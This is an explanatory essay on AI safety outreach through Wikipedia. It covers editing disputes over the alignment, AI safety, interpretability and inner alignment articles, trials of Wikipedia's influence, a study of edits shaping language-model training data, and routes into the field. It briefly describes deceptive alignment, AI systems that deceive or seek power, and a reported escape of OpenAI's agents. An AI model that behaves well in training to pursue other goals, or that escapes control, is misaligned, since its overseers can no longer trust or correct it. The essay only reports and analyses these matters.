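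Recruiting new editors in general is a different matter. Wiki Education's *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* (2026) reports that the organisation brings in about 19% of all new active editors on English Wikipedia. An AI safety group could likewise run an editing workshop, provided it didn't tell participants which side to take. Publishing a list of AI safety articles that need work falls somewhere in between, because the group wouldn't be asking anyone to take a side but would be sending people who mostly share one view to the same pages.

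People who want to add new articles on AI safety to English Wikipedia can't ask a chatbot to draft them. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence* reproduces an earlier rule that editors shouldn't use language models to create new articles from scratch. English Wikipedia has since banned articles written by language models, with exceptions for suggesting copyedits and for translation.

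### Where does filling a gap become advocacy?

People who edit Wikipedia as outreach want to spread a concern, and Wikipedia's rules neither forbid nor reward that motive. Other editors judge what these people write and what ties they have, but in practice may also guess at their motives. Answering criticism by citing page views, or by explaining that the future of humanity is at stake, is likely to make other editors more suspicious.

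Suppose an editor who fears extinction from AI finds that an article on AI safety omits the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement. She can fill the gap by describing the statement, citing a newspaper and including published criticism. But writing that scientists agree AI may destroy humanity would present the signatories' view as a consensus. If she also added her accurate, sourced description to the biographies of hundreds of signatories, the additions would together promote the statement, and other editors would have good reason to remove most of them.

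The first and third cases show why checking sentences one by one isn't enough. Tomasik rejects self-promotion and advises people to look for "lacunae" in Wikipedia, then fill the ones where wider knowledge of the subject would do the most good. This respects the rules, but choosing subjects is also a way to pursue a cause. Tomasik avoided articles on ecology, for example, because he thought conservationists were more likely to use them than people who want to reduce the suffering of wild animals. No rule obliges a volunteer to write about ecology, so an editor can be neutral in every article and still influence which subjects Wikipedia covers well.

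That is mostly harmless when people act alone, since nearly all volunteers write about what interests them. Commenters on Bush's post noticed, for example, that many of Wikipedia's most carefully vetted articles are about hurricanes. It is more of a problem when a group with a shared position on a disputed question coordinates its choices. A useful check is whether its members would add a strong published objection to their own view if they noticed it was missing.

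The effective altruists who proposed the five criteria suggest similar limits. They advise people to fix real gaps in quality and coverage, warn that flattering accounts of their own causes will probably backfire, and recommend staying away from controversial political subjects. That was easier for AI safety when few people had heard of it. Now that both sides have spent tens of millions of dollars on an election, the advice is a reason to avoid many of the articles that a worried member of the public would look up first, and to edit technical articles with fewer readers instead.

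Being open about an editing plan helps, but how much depends on who hears about it. The team that rewrote the alignment article announced its work on the talk page and shared public drafts, so other editors could object early. A LessWrong post, *Mech interp wiki page and why you should edit Wikipedia*, accompanied the mechanistic interpretability article, and a Wikipedia editor then cited the post on the talk page under the heading "Bad sourcing, COI editing".

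## What happened when AI safety researchers wrote Wikipedia articles?

People in the AI safety field wrote or rewrote Wikipedia's articles on AI alignment, AI safety and mechanistic interpretability. A fourth article, on inner alignment, relied almost entirely on the field's own websites. Other editors challenged all four over their sources, their writers' motives or both. The alignment article fared best, probably because its main writer had asked for objections months before publishing.

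### AI alignment

In August 2020 the Wikipedia editor SoerenMind, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, proposed an article on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. According to Wikipedia's *Talk:AI alignment*, he named his research group, said he had worked in four AI safety labs and acknowledged that some of his former groups might have views on the subject. He then asked three editors of an existing article on the "AI control problem" whether they supported his plan.

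The editors who replied to SoerenMind were friendly, but they changed his plan. One suggested improving an existing article instead of adding another, and he eventually did. Editors later renamed that article "AI alignment". Johncdraper warned him within two hours that conference papers and preprints might not be good enough as sources. Rolf H Nelson assured him that studying a subject professionally is not in itself a conflict of interest, but added that much of Wikipedia's material on the subject was already too difficult for most readers.

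Nelson also explained how to use a paper that had not been peer-reviewed, taking as his example one in which AI safety researchers proposed a training method and compared it with other people's. He thought Wikipedia could cite the paper for uncontroversial facts and for the comparison, because the researchers were recognised experts, but that their own method needed an independent source.

SoerenMind posted a full draft in January 2021, invited criticism and published it on 7 February. The next day David Gerard, a veteran Wikipedia administrator, objected to the many papers it cited from arXiv, a website where researchers can post work without peer review. He said they made the article seem "puffed-up" and that editors should either replace them or remove them along with the claims they supported.

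SoerenMind replied in under seven hours. He thanked Gerard, said he had removed many of the papers and the claims that relied on them, and asked him to name the three to five worst that remained. He defended the rest, saying that some of the field's most respected papers had appeared only on arXiv and that he had backed each one with a secondary source. Gerard did not reply in that thread. Three weeks later SoerenMind said he would remove the banner warning readers about unreliable sources unless someone objected within seven days.

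A second disagreement was about balance. Nelson had approved the new text but wanted it to cover popular views from outside the field, such as the idea that people could just unplug a dangerous AI. He asked other editors about two passages that SoerenMind had cut, and admitted he might be biased because he may have written them. SoerenMind answered that a new section on off switches covered one of the topics, and he wouldn't strongly oppose restoring the other. An expert may easily leave out an objection he considers naive, even though many readers will think of it first.

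SoerenMind announced a second rewrite in June 2022, explaining that alignment had moved from philosophy towards technical research that major newspapers covered. This time he dealt with the sourcing problem before posting his draft on Wikipedia. The draft used preprints only for claims that a secondary source, such as a survey, news article or book, also supported. He made a few exceptions for facts that were easy to check, such as whether a particular researcher had warned about a risk. His collaborators included two people from the Center for AI Safety and a copy editor.

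In autumn 2026 the article again carried warning banners, one about its sources and one about its style. Anyone can edit the article, so the banners may concern text that other people have added since. The article names sceptics of the danger, including the AI researchers François Chollet and Yann LeCun, after a long list of scientists who have warned about it.

### How much of the alignment article do people read?

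The team reported about 20,000 unique readers in one month after the second rewrite. If they behaved like other Wikipedia readers, most left within a minute, but a minority may have stayed much longer. Suppose that 70% of the 20,000 read for half a minute and 30% for three minutes:

*14,000 × 0.5 + 6,000 × 3 = 25,000 minutes a month*

In this invented example, the patient 30% of readers account for 72% of the reading time. Total reading time is 300,000 minutes a year, so it would take the article about 15 years to match the 4.6 million viewer minutes that William Kiely estimated for *Writing Doom*. The comparison is a little unfair to the article because its readers had usually sought out the subject.

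What people learn in a minute depends on the order of the text. In the autumn 2026 version, about the first 235 words define alignment and explain how AI systems can exploit badly chosen goals, seek power and deceive people. The next sentence reports that prominent researchers and company leaders think misaligned AI could endanger civilisation. Someone reading 250 words a minute would be in the middle of that sentence after one minute.

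Many people leave much sooner. One person who commented on the team's announcement said he often reads only an article's first paragraph, to find out what something is. The first paragraph of the alignment article has 43 words and doesn't mention danger. An encyclopedia article should start with a definition, but anyone who edits Wikipedia to spread concern should expect many readers to learn the definition without becoming concerned. Shortening the article may not help much either. An editor who cut about 43 kilobytes from it doubted that many readers would notice, because most of what he removed was formatting code.

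### AI safety

Joshua Clymer began the Wikipedia article on AI safety in November 2022. In July 2023 it drew an accusation of astroturfing, which means disguising an organised campaign as the work of unconnected people. It also received a tag warning of a conflict of interest.

An accusation of this kind is harder to answer than Gerard's complaint about alignment. SoerenMind could delete a weak source in a few minutes, but no change to an article can prove that its writer acted alone. The accusation is also hard to prove, because people who share a worry may write about it without anyone organising them. The useful evidence is who employs, funds or instructs the writer. Writers will usually seem more credible if they disclose this before editing rather than after an accusation.

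By autumn 2026 the article no longer had a warning banner. It quotes the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who in 2015 compared fears about human-level AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, and it reports that AI researchers disagree widely about the risks. Other editors have kept it up to date with events such as the escape of OpenAI's agents and Jacob Coxon's resignation.

The article still divides the field's research into robustness, monitoring and alignment, and cites papers by AI safety researchers for this division. Relying on them is reasonable, because they know best how their field divides its work, but it means an article can treat sceptics fairly and still define the subject as insiders do.

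### Mechanistic interpretability

Two people wrote Wikipedia's article on mechanistic interpretability in spring 2025 because they were surprised that none existed. An early version from May described the field as trying to turn neural networks, which people generally see as black boxes, into components that humans can understand.

AryamanA, a contributor with more technical knowledge, then rewrote much of the article *Mechanistic interpretability*. His draft, *User:AryamanA/Draft:Mechanistic interpretability*, described the goal as fully reverse-engineering neural networks, much as a programmer might work out how a compiled program functions. By August the article opened in almost the same words, and AryamanA believed he had written most of its text.

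According to one of the article's creators, Google didn't list it for the first few months, until a volunteer who checks new Wikipedia pages had approved it. It then became a top result. A new article may therefore reach almost nobody until another editor reviews it.

Around that time, the creators posted on LessWrong to encourage others to edit Wikipedia. They presented editing as a low-effort way to build the field and listed AI safety topics with missing or very short articles. In the first version, they also promised tips on how to avoid breaking Wikipedia's rules, but didn't include any. When a reader pointed this out, they reworded the promise. The reader replied that they should at least link to the rules on conflicts of interest, notability and sources, because many enthusiastic newcomers might annoy existing editors and leave the articles worse off.

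His warning proved partly right. Gerard cited the post against the article on its talk page. Editors also removed some of AryamanA's additions for citing arXiv papers, even though other researchers cite those papers heavily. AryamanA wondered whether the comments under the LessWrong post had turned editors against the article. He wrote that he would now rather produce something separate than get dragged into the dispute.

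The post may not have caused the removals, since Gerard had made the same complaint about the alignment article in 2021 without such a post to cite. It did give critics written evidence that the article's creators wanted to build a field. AryamanA bore some of the consequences, though he says he had done his substantial editing before the post appeared.

The article's sources have improved since. In autumn 2026 it had 16 references, most of them to journals, conference proceedings and publications such as The Economist, and only one to an arXiv paper. A Wired article from October 2025 and a survey in the journal *ACM Computing Surveys* from June 2026 had not been published at the time of the dispute. Someone who had waited a year would have found the article easier to write and defend. The opening has also become more modest, and now gives the researchers' goal as understanding how neural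 networks work rather than *fully* reverse-engineering them.

### Inner alignment

Inner alignment is the problem of making sure that an AI system learns the goal its designers trained it to pursue. For example, a system trained to finish mazes whose exits are always green might learn to head for anything green. On 20 June 2025, Wikipedia's article on inner alignment had seven references, which led to LessWrong, its sister site the AI Alignment Forum, Medium, LinkedIn and AISafety.info, a website that explains AI safety to newcomers. Five days later, an editor called Elestrophe nominated the article for deletion, having found no reliable secondary source that discussed the idea.

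The debate in Wikipedia's *Articles for deletion/Inner alignment* (2025) was mostly about whether a concept that many researchers use has enough literature for an encyclopedia article. One defender argued that AI moves too fast for Wikipedia to wait for proper sources. Another editor replied that the ban on original research forbids writing before the sources exist. A. B., who also wanted to keep the article, added several academic papers and found over 300 results on Google Scholar, though these show only that the phrase appears somewhere in each document.

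Elestrophe read six of the publications that people had put forward:

- One, in the journal *Scientific Reports*, was about inner alignment. It showed that no general procedure can determine whether every possible AI model is aligned. Elestrophe pointed out that this follows directly from a theorem 74 years old, but accepted the paper as support for the definition.
- Another used "inner" and "outer" alignment for two stages of adapting a language model, which is a different meaning.
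- A third was a survey that asked people to rate possible futures, with inner alignment among the items.
- The remaining three mentioned inner alignment once each, and one of those mentions was in a footnote.

The article went well beyond what these sources supported. Somebody had expanded a single sentence from one of them into two paragraphs on techniques for making AI helpful and honest. Another passage described an AI that learned to circle for points in a boat-racing game instead of finishing the race. The article presented this as a failure of inner alignment, but the cited paper didn't make that connection. It may well be right, but drawing it without a source counts as original research.

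One defender also argued that the article should stay because inner alignment is crucial to preventing human extinction. Gerard answered that if the article connected language models with human extinction, it fell under Wikipedia's rules on fringe theories, which require stronger sources. Another defender, who works in emergency management, objected that AI companies' own teams on catastrophic risk show that the danger isn't a fringe idea. An opponent replied that companies might employ such teams for publicity without believing in the danger. Editors then collapsed part of the exchange as irrelevant to the article. The appeal to extinction had not led anyone to provide stronger sources.

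By 28 June five editors had argued for keeping the article, and five, including Elestrophe, for deleting it or moving it out of public view until someone improved it. One of the five editors who wanted to keep it had edited little else on Wikipedia. Gerard had already cut everything that was unsourced or relied on blogs or preprints, which left three paragraphs and two references before A. B. and others added more. After reading Elestrophe's analysis, A. B. said many people would call the topic notable but the article "trash", and suggested merging it into the article on AI alignment.

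It isn't clear how the debate ended, but the separate article on inner alignment had probably gone by autumn 2026. Wikipedia's articles on AI alignment and deceptive alignment briefly explained the term at that time, but neither linked to an article about it, which editors normally do when one exists.

Deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue a different goal later, did have its own article. VentureBeat and TechCrunch have reported on experiments on the subject, which gave editors independent sources that the more abstract idea lacked. Even so, four of the article's seven references are arXiv papers.

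### The dispute over David Gerard

Gerard challenged three of the four articles. To some people in AI safety, this looks like a vendetta. The best-known version of the charge is *Reliable Sources*, a long essay in which TracingWoodgrains accuses Gerard of using Wikipedia's sourcing rules against people he dislikes, including the "rationalists", the online community associated with LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky. TracingWoodgrains says he has strong opinions about the matter and is not a disinterested observer. When he asked Gerard to comment, Gerard replied that he couldn't see this as a productive use of his time.

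The essay describes Gerard as a Wikipedia administrator since 2004 who has made more than 200,000 edits, at least 50,000 of them aimed at removing sources that editors consider unreliable. He also helps run RationalWiki, a separate website that mocks rationalists and effective altruists, among others. According to TracingWoodgrains, he gives interviews to journalists who cover subjects he cares about, then makes sure Wikipedia quotes the resulting articles.

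Much of the essay's case against Gerard is that he applies double standards. On RationalWiki, for example, he added a scathing line about the Huffington Post's honesty, but on Wikipedia he defended it as a normal news organisation. This example is weaker than it first appears, because a joke on a website meant for mockery isn't a considered verdict. The essay's better evidence is an older text that Gerard largely wrote. It contains a warning that editors can gut articles by applying the guideline on reliable sources mechanically, which is roughly what his critics now accuse him of doing.

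Gerard's position is that if reliable sources haven't covered something, "the real world didn't care". There is a good argument for being strict about sources. Most readers can't tell a sound preprint from a bad one, and neither can most of the volunteers who settle disputes, but they can check where a claim was published. Strict sourcing suits AI research badly, however, because important papers in the field often appear only on arXiv.

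The disputes over AI articles can be explained without a vendetta, and an editor who dislikes a community can still be right that its article cites LinkedIn. Johncdraper had warned SoerenMind about preprints six months before Gerard complained, and SoerenMind said that the complaint had improved the article. Elestrophe, rather than Gerard, nominated the article on inner alignment and checked its sources most carefully.

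Personal hostility could still influence which articles editors treat strictly. The article on deceptive alignment has no warning banner even though more than half of its references are preprints, but it may have attracted less attention. Gerard's tone is also unlikely to encourage newcomers to stay. In the deletion debate, he suggested moving the article on inner alignment to arXiv, "or maybe viXra", a site known for publishing almost anything.

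People in AI safety have in turn made the dispute more personal. Under the post about mechanistic interpretability, one commenter asked its creators how they planned to deal with Gerard, and another proposed counting how many of their edits he reverted. Editors who read that page could see people discussing a Wikipedia administrator as an obstacle, which made it easier to believe that a hostile group was coming.

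### Why did the alignment article fare better?

SoerenMind still faced criticism after his disclosure, but the disclosure kept Gerard's objections to particular papers, and SoerenMind could address those objections. His early proposal also let editors influence the article before he had put much work into it. Nelson helped decide what the article could cite and later checked the result, so he had some stake in its success.

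The creators of the mechanistic interpretability article were open too, but they made their appeal on LessWrong, to people who mostly shared their aims. Unlike a LessWrong post, a notice on a talk page gives a writer useful criticism before the edits appear, because it reaches the people most likely to object.

The largest difference was the order of work. For his second rewrite, SoerenMind decided which sources he could use, then limited his claims to what they supported. On inner alignment, the writers first described what people in the field believe, and their defenders then searched for papers to cite. This produced references that didn't support the sentences they were cited for, which damaged the article's reputation more than having few references.

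These are only four cases, and they differ in other ways. Alignment is a broader subject than inner alignment and has more literature. SoerenMind also began in 2020, when fewer people outside the field cared how Wikipedia described it. His approach may have worked partly because the subject was still obscure, and a researcher who copied it in 2026 might get a less friendly reception.

Some subjects aren't well enough defined for a Wikipedia article. A researcher in agent foundations, the theory of how goal-directed systems reason and act, considered writing a review of the field but gave up because too few people meant the same thing by the term. He thought a Wikipedia article would only express its writer's opinion of what the field should be.

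## Does editing Wikipedia change what people and AI systems say?

No study has tested whether editing Wikipedia's articles on AI safety changes what people or AI systems say. The closest evidence comes from two randomised trials, one on chemistry and one on Spanish tourism, and a 2026 study of language models and animal welfare. Both trials found that Wikipedia influenced people, but on subjects hardly anyone has strong feelings about.

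### Chemistry articles

Similar wording in a new Wikipedia article and new chemistry papers doesn't show that chemists read Wikipedia, because the same breakthrough may have led to both. Thompson and Hanley (2017), in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*, got around this problem by randomly choosing which articles to publish.

The researchers first searched textbooks and course outlines from universities such as Harvard and Cambridge for topics that Wikipedia lacked. Wikipedia already covered 93% of the advanced undergraduate topics but only 47% of the graduate ones. Doctoral students wrote 43 articles on missing topics for $100 each. In January 2015 the researchers uploaded about half of them, chosen at random, and held back the rest for comparison. The articles averaged only about 240 words.

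The researchers then compared the wording of each article with papers in leading chemistry journals, using papers from before the upload and from three to nine months after it. Two texts scored higher if they shared unusual words, so "hydrastine" counted for much more than "the". The average score was about 1.48%. Afterwards it rose by 0.0075 percentage points for the uploaded articles and fell by 0.0255 for the others:

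*effect = 0.0075 − (−0.0255) = 0.033 percentage points*

That is about 2% of the starting score. More than three-quarters of the effect comes from chemists moving away from the topics whose articles the researchers held back. This is a fair comparison, because research interests change all the time and the held-back articles show what would have happened anyway. But each group had only about 21 articles, so a few topics going out of fashion could have affected the result. The statistical tests allow for this, but they are less reliable with so few articles.

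A 2% change is hard to interpret in practical terms. In an early version of the paper, Thompson and Hanley estimated that Wikipedia influenced one in every 830 words of related papers and was about 2,000 times as cost-effective as the usual ways of spreading research. In a later version, they estimated that each article influenced about 250 papers "to some extent" and lowered the cost-effectiveness figure to about 120 times. Such a large revision suggests that the direction of the effect is more reliable than any estimate of its size.

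The effect was largest in the introductions of papers and about half as large in methods sections. Chemists may use Wikipedia more to describe their field than to plan experiments, although they would have planned most of these experiments before the articles appeared. The effect was also larger in rich countries, and the researchers found none in the poorest. *Wikipedia has become a science reference source*, a Science News report on the trial, instead said the effect was stronger in countries with weaker economies.

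In the trial's best-known result, papers cited in the uploaded articles went on to receive 91% more citations than papers cited in the held-back articles. This figure deserves little weight. Two statistical models produced it, but a third found a smaller difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison covered only 107 papers, and none of the three models adjusted for each paper's citations before the trial. When Thompson and Hanley made that adjustment in the early version, they found no clear overall link between an article's page views and later citations, although papers that were already well cited still seemed to benefit.

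A second wave of the trial, using 45 econometrics articles, found no significant average effect. Those articles each got about 100 views a month, compared with more than 4,400 for the chemistry articles, so few economists could have learned anything from them. The AI alignment article has about 20,000 readers a month, which is much closer to the chemistry articles' readership.

### City pages

Hinnosaar, Hinnosaar and colleagues measured what people did after reading Wikipedia in *Wikipedia Matters* (2020). They chose the pages on 60 Spanish cities in the Dutch, French, German and Italian editions, 240 pages in all. For each city, they picked two of the four languages at random and added a photo and about two paragraphs on sights and culture to those pages, with most of the text translated from Spanish or English Wikipedia.

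Spanish hotels have to record where their guests live, so when the researchers had improved a city's German page but not its French one, they could check whether visits from Germany rose relative to visits from France. A festival or a new airport would usually attract visitors from both countries, so it was less likely to distort the comparison.

The additions raised overnight stays by about 9% on average during the tourist season. Stays rose by about 33% where the page had been very short but didn't change where it was already fairly full. Views of the improved pages rose by about 11%, while Google searches for the cities didn't rise, so the extra visitors probably came because of Wikipedia rather than a general rise in interest.

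The researchers couldn't tell how many of these tourists would otherwise have gone to another Spanish city. A hotel owner benefits either way, but improving every city's page might increase Spanish tourism as a whole by much less than 9%.

The Dutch part of the experiment failed because editors deleted every addition within 24 hours. In the other three languages, about 93% of the added text was still there at the start of the following year. The 9% figure leaves out the Dutch pages. That is reasonable for measuring what people do when they can read an edit, but someone planning a campaign can't exclude the failures in advance. The researchers say counting the Dutch pages would make the effect slightly smaller and less certain.

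### Would edits about AI risk work as well?

The trials give some reason to think that writing about AI safety on Wikipedia could influence people, especially where Wikipedia has little on the subject. Both found effects from adding missing material, and the tourism trial found none from adding to fuller pages. If the same pattern holds for AI safety, a new article on a missing technical topic, or a translation of a full article into a language that has only a short one, would have more influence than another paragraph in the long English article on alignment.

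But a tourist reading about a cathedral is probably already planning a holiday and has no reason to resist the information. Someone reading about the risk of extinction from AI may have firm opinions or have heard the opposite from someone they trust. Acting on the article would also take more effort than changing where to stay on holiday.

Wikipedia's neutrality requirement also makes the effect harder to predict. The tourism researchers added attractive facts about each city without having to include reasons not to visit. A neutral section on AI risk has to include the views of experts who find extinction implausible, and some readers will come away less worried. Even if a trial found a large effect on opinion, it might not be the effect campaigners want.

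Thompson and Hanley's method also could not distinguish using an idea from believing it, because a paper arguing that deceptive alignment will never happen would use much the same vocabulary as one arguing that it is likely. The chemistry result therefore makes it plausible that a Wikipedia article could spread the field's terms among researchers, but it is weak evidence on whether those researchers would come to share the field's concerns.

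Wikipedia content about AI safety is probably more likely to be deleted than content about Spanish cities. Editors removed sourced tourist information about the cities from an entire language edition within a day, and editors have already challenged several articles about AI safety.

### A voting theorem on YouTube

Page views may understate an article's influence if a few of its readers have large audiences. One editor, after only a few months on Wikipedia, rewrote the article on Arrow's impossibility theorem, which shows, roughly, that any reasonable way of counting ranked ballots can let a losing candidate change who wins. The editor made the article easier to follow and focused it on this point.

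Veritasium, a science channel that AI safety groups have approached, then released a video on the theorem. The editor recognised the article's whole outline in the video, and many of its lines almost word for word. Most viewers had presumably never opened the article.

This route of influence is plausible, since anyone making a video on an unfamiliar subject needs a clear overview. It could be useful for AI safety too. Hank Green relied heavily on his sponsor's material for the SciShow episode, and a good encyclopedia article would give presenters another source to check a sponsor's claims against.

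The case doesn't show how often this happens, because editors whose articles nobody copies have nothing similar to report. The comparison is also the editor's own, and two explanations of the same theorem will share some structure anyway. Veritasium might well have made a video about the theorem without the rewrite, in which case the editor influenced how the channel explained it, not whether people heard of it.

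Rare successes can still matter. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one rewritten article in 1,000 becomes the basis of a video with five million views. That would average 5,000 video views per article, slightly more than one month's readership of a chemistry article in the trial. That average is worth considering when deciding whether to edit, even though any one article is very unlikely to lead to such a video.

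### Language models as readers

AI companies train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, adjusting it to reduce its errors. Wikipedia is a standard part of that text. Three public training collections, The Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, give it two to five times the weight its size alone would justify. Some chatbots also search the web while answering and may cite a Wikipedia article they find.

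These two routes work at different speeds. A chatbot that searches the web could repeat an edit the same day, and would normally stop once another editor had deleted it. A model trained on a stored copy of Wikipedia misses later edits, so it may keep repeating a claim long after editors have removed it.

In 2026 Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck studied the training route using edits by Pro-Animal Wikipedians, volunteers who add facts about animal welfare to articles on other subjects. The volunteers had made 125 edits across 115 articles, including those on McDonald's, the late senator Dianne Feinstein and the African Development Bank. The researchers wrote 80 questions about animal welfare, such as what Aldi's policy is, and 90 other questions about the same organisations and people, such as how many stores Aldi has. They then ran three tests on small models from Meta's Llama family.

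For the first test, they paired 36 of the edits with 36 passages on other subjects from the same articles. They calculated how training on each passage would change the model, and how closely that change matched the one each question called for. If the subject made no difference, about half of the five best-matching passages for each question would be about animal welfare. The share was 68% for the animal welfare questions and about half for the others.

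In the second test, they gave a model extra training on 118 of the volunteers' texts and 118 unrelated Wikipedia articles, then estimated how leaving out each text would have changed its predictions. In all five runs, each with the texts in a different order, the ten most influential texts for questions about animal welfare came from the volunteers. The edits that ranked highly most consistently gave specific commitments and dates, such as a promise by Olive Garden's owner to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Vaguer material, such as scorecard ratings, did less well.

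For the third test, they trained one model on the volunteers' texts and another on the unrelated articles, then measured how well each predicted both kinds of text. The scores below measure perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

| Model | Animal welfare text | Other Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 11.9 | 15.5 |
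| Trained on animal welfare edits | 8.4 | 16.1 |
| Trained on other articles | 12.4 | 11.4 |

Each model got better at predicting the kind of text it was trained on and slightly worse at predicting the other kind. This is unsurprising, especially since the researchers seem to have tested the models on the same passages they used for training, and training on a passage makes its words easier to predict.

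### Did the models' answers change?

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck measured how well models predict text, and found that text about animal welfare helps a model predict text on the same subject. They acknowledge that connecting this to what a chatbot says in conversation is a task for later research. The study doesn't show that a chatbot's answers changed, or that a model would raise animal welfare more often, describe a company more critically or give more weight to the welfare of hens.

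The training was also very different from a company's. The volunteers' edits made up half of the texts in the second test. English Wikipedia had about 5.3 million articles in 2017, by Thompson and Hanley's count, so 115 edited articles would be about one in 46,000. Their share would be even smaller once a company added the rest of the web. Companies also train their models further on how to answer questions, which can change how a chatbot handles a disputed subject.

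The researchers think the effect in a commercial model would be only two to five times weaker than in their tests, because companies train their models on Wikipedia several times, larger models memorise more of their training data, and news reports and advocacy groups repeat many of the same facts. But if a model would have learned about Olive Garden's eggs from a newspaper anyway, the Wikipedia edit may have added very little.

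They conclude that the 125 edits have already influenced the chatbots that millions of people use. This is possible, but they didn't test any of those chatbots. A fairly simple test would be to ask the same questions of versions of a chatbot trained before and after the edits, including questions about similar companies whose articles the volunteers hadn't touched. If the answers changed only for companies whose articles the volunteers had edited, that would be much better evidence.

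For AI safety, a Wikipedia edit would probably matter most on a narrow factual question. The web already contains so much argument about whether AI will kill everyone that one more paragraph is unlikely to change how a model discusses it. Far fewer sources cover a lesser-known promise, such as what a company said it would do before releasing a model, and when it said so.

### Does this invite manipulation?

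One objection to this method is that anyone can use it. The study recommends Wikipedia editing to advocacy groups as a cheap way to influence AI systems, and suggests that a small group of volunteers could make several hundred edits. A meat producer or an AI company could pay for thousands. Wikipedia bans advocacy, but editors would struggle to detect a campaign that added accurate, sourced sentences across unrelated articles.

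Accuracy is a partial defence of such edits. The African Development Bank has faced criticism for financing factory farming, and readers may want to know that. But accurate additions to 115 articles can still collectively promote a cause, as would adding the extinction statement to hundreds of biographies. Wikipedia readers can check the edit history to see who added a fact, but people who get the same fact from a chatbot usually can't.

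Supporters can reply that companies already employ people to improve their image online, and that publishing the method helps Wikipedia's editors and AI developers watch for it. The study also found no sign that the edits affected predictions on unrelated questions, so any harm might be limited. These are good reasons to publish the research but weaker reasons to copy the campaign, because a method that works best unnoticed is hard to reconcile with Wikipedia's rules.

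A sensible limit is to make only edits that would be worth making even if no AI system read Wikipedia. This would allow filling a real gap in the article on interpretability, but not adding a paragraph about extinction to the article on every company that uses AI. AI safety groups also risk more than most groups by exceeding this limit, because they warn the public about people gaining hidden influence over AI systems.

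### Fewer readers and new editors

If page views of the alignment article fell by 8%, as Wikipedia's overall page views recently did, the article would lose about 1,600 readers a month. That loss is small compared with the uncertainty about what each reader learns from it.

In a 2026 essay for The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper, former Wikimedia Foundation chair Christophe Henner calculates that yearly page views across Wikimedia's sites fell by 9% between 2016 and 2025, while the number of internet users rose by 83%. He suspects that human readership fell further, because the filters miss some automated visitors. He doubts that AI summaries are the main cause, and thinks that younger people have stopped searching for articles and now scroll through fragments of information.

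If chatbots pass on what Wikipedia contains, an edit could reach more people even as page views fall. Henner thinks this is probably happening already, but says Wikimedia is "flying blind" because it doesn't measure how people use its content elsewhere. He also cites Stanford research that found users clicked through from AI chatbots 0.33% of the time, compared with 8.6% for Google Search. An editor who carefully balances a section on AI risk therefore can't assume that chatbot users will see that balance.

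Wikipedia is losing new editors faster than readers. According to the essay in The Signpost, monthly registrations fell 36%, from 317,000 in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025, while the number of edits rose 37%. AI safety researchers who joined now would be more useful to Wikipedia than they would have been in 2016, as long as they didn't create more cleanup work for a shrinking group of volunteers.

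## How do people without technical training join the field?

Newcomers without technical training usually meet people who work on AI safety through a course, a local group or a campaign. BlueDot Impact, which has taught over 10,000 people, has published useful figures on what some of its students did next, but it hasn't published a comparison with similar people who didn't take a course. Critics inside and outside the field also complain that the field's recruits are too much alike.

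### What does each route ask of a newcomer?

Robert Miles started AISafety.info, a question-and-answer site that covers common beginner questions, such as why people couldn't just switch off a dangerous system. Someone who would feel silly asking a colleague can read one answer in a few minutes and leave. Because people use the site privately, nobody knows whether they go on to do anything further.

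BlueDot Impact offers a free 90-minute course for beginners and free full courses that take 25 to 40 hours, either in one intensive week or part-time over several. Most students start with "AGI Strategy", which covers where AI is heading and what would make it go well. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, loosely means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) A lawyer or civil servant might then take the governance course, while the technical course is for people who already have technical skills. BlueDot also offers grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs for the field. For some newcomers the grants probably matter more than free tuition, since a teacher can't easily go months without pay even if they can study in the evenings.

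Student groups usually ask for an hour or two a week to read and argue about a text. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups at the University of Cambridge, and according to its *About us* page, it has since raised $71 million. Some youth groups campaign instead. Encode, which Sneha Revanur founded while at school, co-sponsored SB 1047, the Californian AI safety bill. Local workshops, which might last an afternoon or a weekend, suit people who don't want a weekly commitment.

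People can also join the field through a union or church they already belong to. The American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders both support the Pro-Human Declaration, so a teacher might hear about AI at a branch meeting from a colleague she trusts. But leaders can endorse a declaration that most of their members haven't thought about, so a union's size is a poor guide to how many people it has brought into the movement.

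PauseAI lets anyone join its public server on the chat platform Discord. Its volunteers protest, petition and try to educate the public. This suits people who already have an opinion and want to act on it right away. Protesting can be riskier than taking a course, though, because an employer may see them protesting outside an AI company.

The Tarbell Fellowship requires the largest commitment of these routes. It trains journalists and pays for them to work at major newsrooms, so applicants need to want a career in journalism, but they don't need to want one in AI research.

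### Do BlueDot's courses work?

The most detailed evidence is BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact*, which follows up with students from one early course. BlueDot received 450 applications, offered 342 places and spent about £440 per student. It judged from the application forms that 18 of the 342 already worked on AI safety. In early 2024 it searched for the students online, sent them a survey and counted 123 who worked on AI safety more or less full-time, 105 more than when they applied.

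BlueDot doesn't claim full credit for all 105. Eighty-five of them had already said they wanted to work in the field, and BlueDot thinks the course helped them get there sooner and do better work. The other 20 had expressed no such interest, and BlueDot believes most of them would otherwise be doing something else. If all 342 took up their places, the course cost about £150,000:

*£150,000 ÷ 105 = about £1,400 per person who joined the field*

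*£150,000 ÷ 20 = about £7,500 per person who joined because of the course*

Even £7,500 would be a good price. It is about half of the smallest grant that BlueDot now gives people to change careers.

The second figure depends on what the 85 would have done without the course. Of the 324 students who weren't already in the field, 105, or 32%, joined it. If all 85 would have joined anyway, 26% of these students would have entered the field without the course. That is plausible for people keen enough to apply, but BlueDot inferred it from their stated plans. The course had a larger effect than BlueDot says if some of the 85 would have given up without it, and a smaller one if some of the 20 would have changed their minds anyway.

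BlueDot could have checked the course's effect by following up the 108 applicants who didn't get an offer. But they were probably weaker candidates, so the comparison would overstate the effect, and there were too few of them to reliably detect a difference of six percentage points. That would take about 850 people in each group, which BlueDot could now manage because it teaches thousands.

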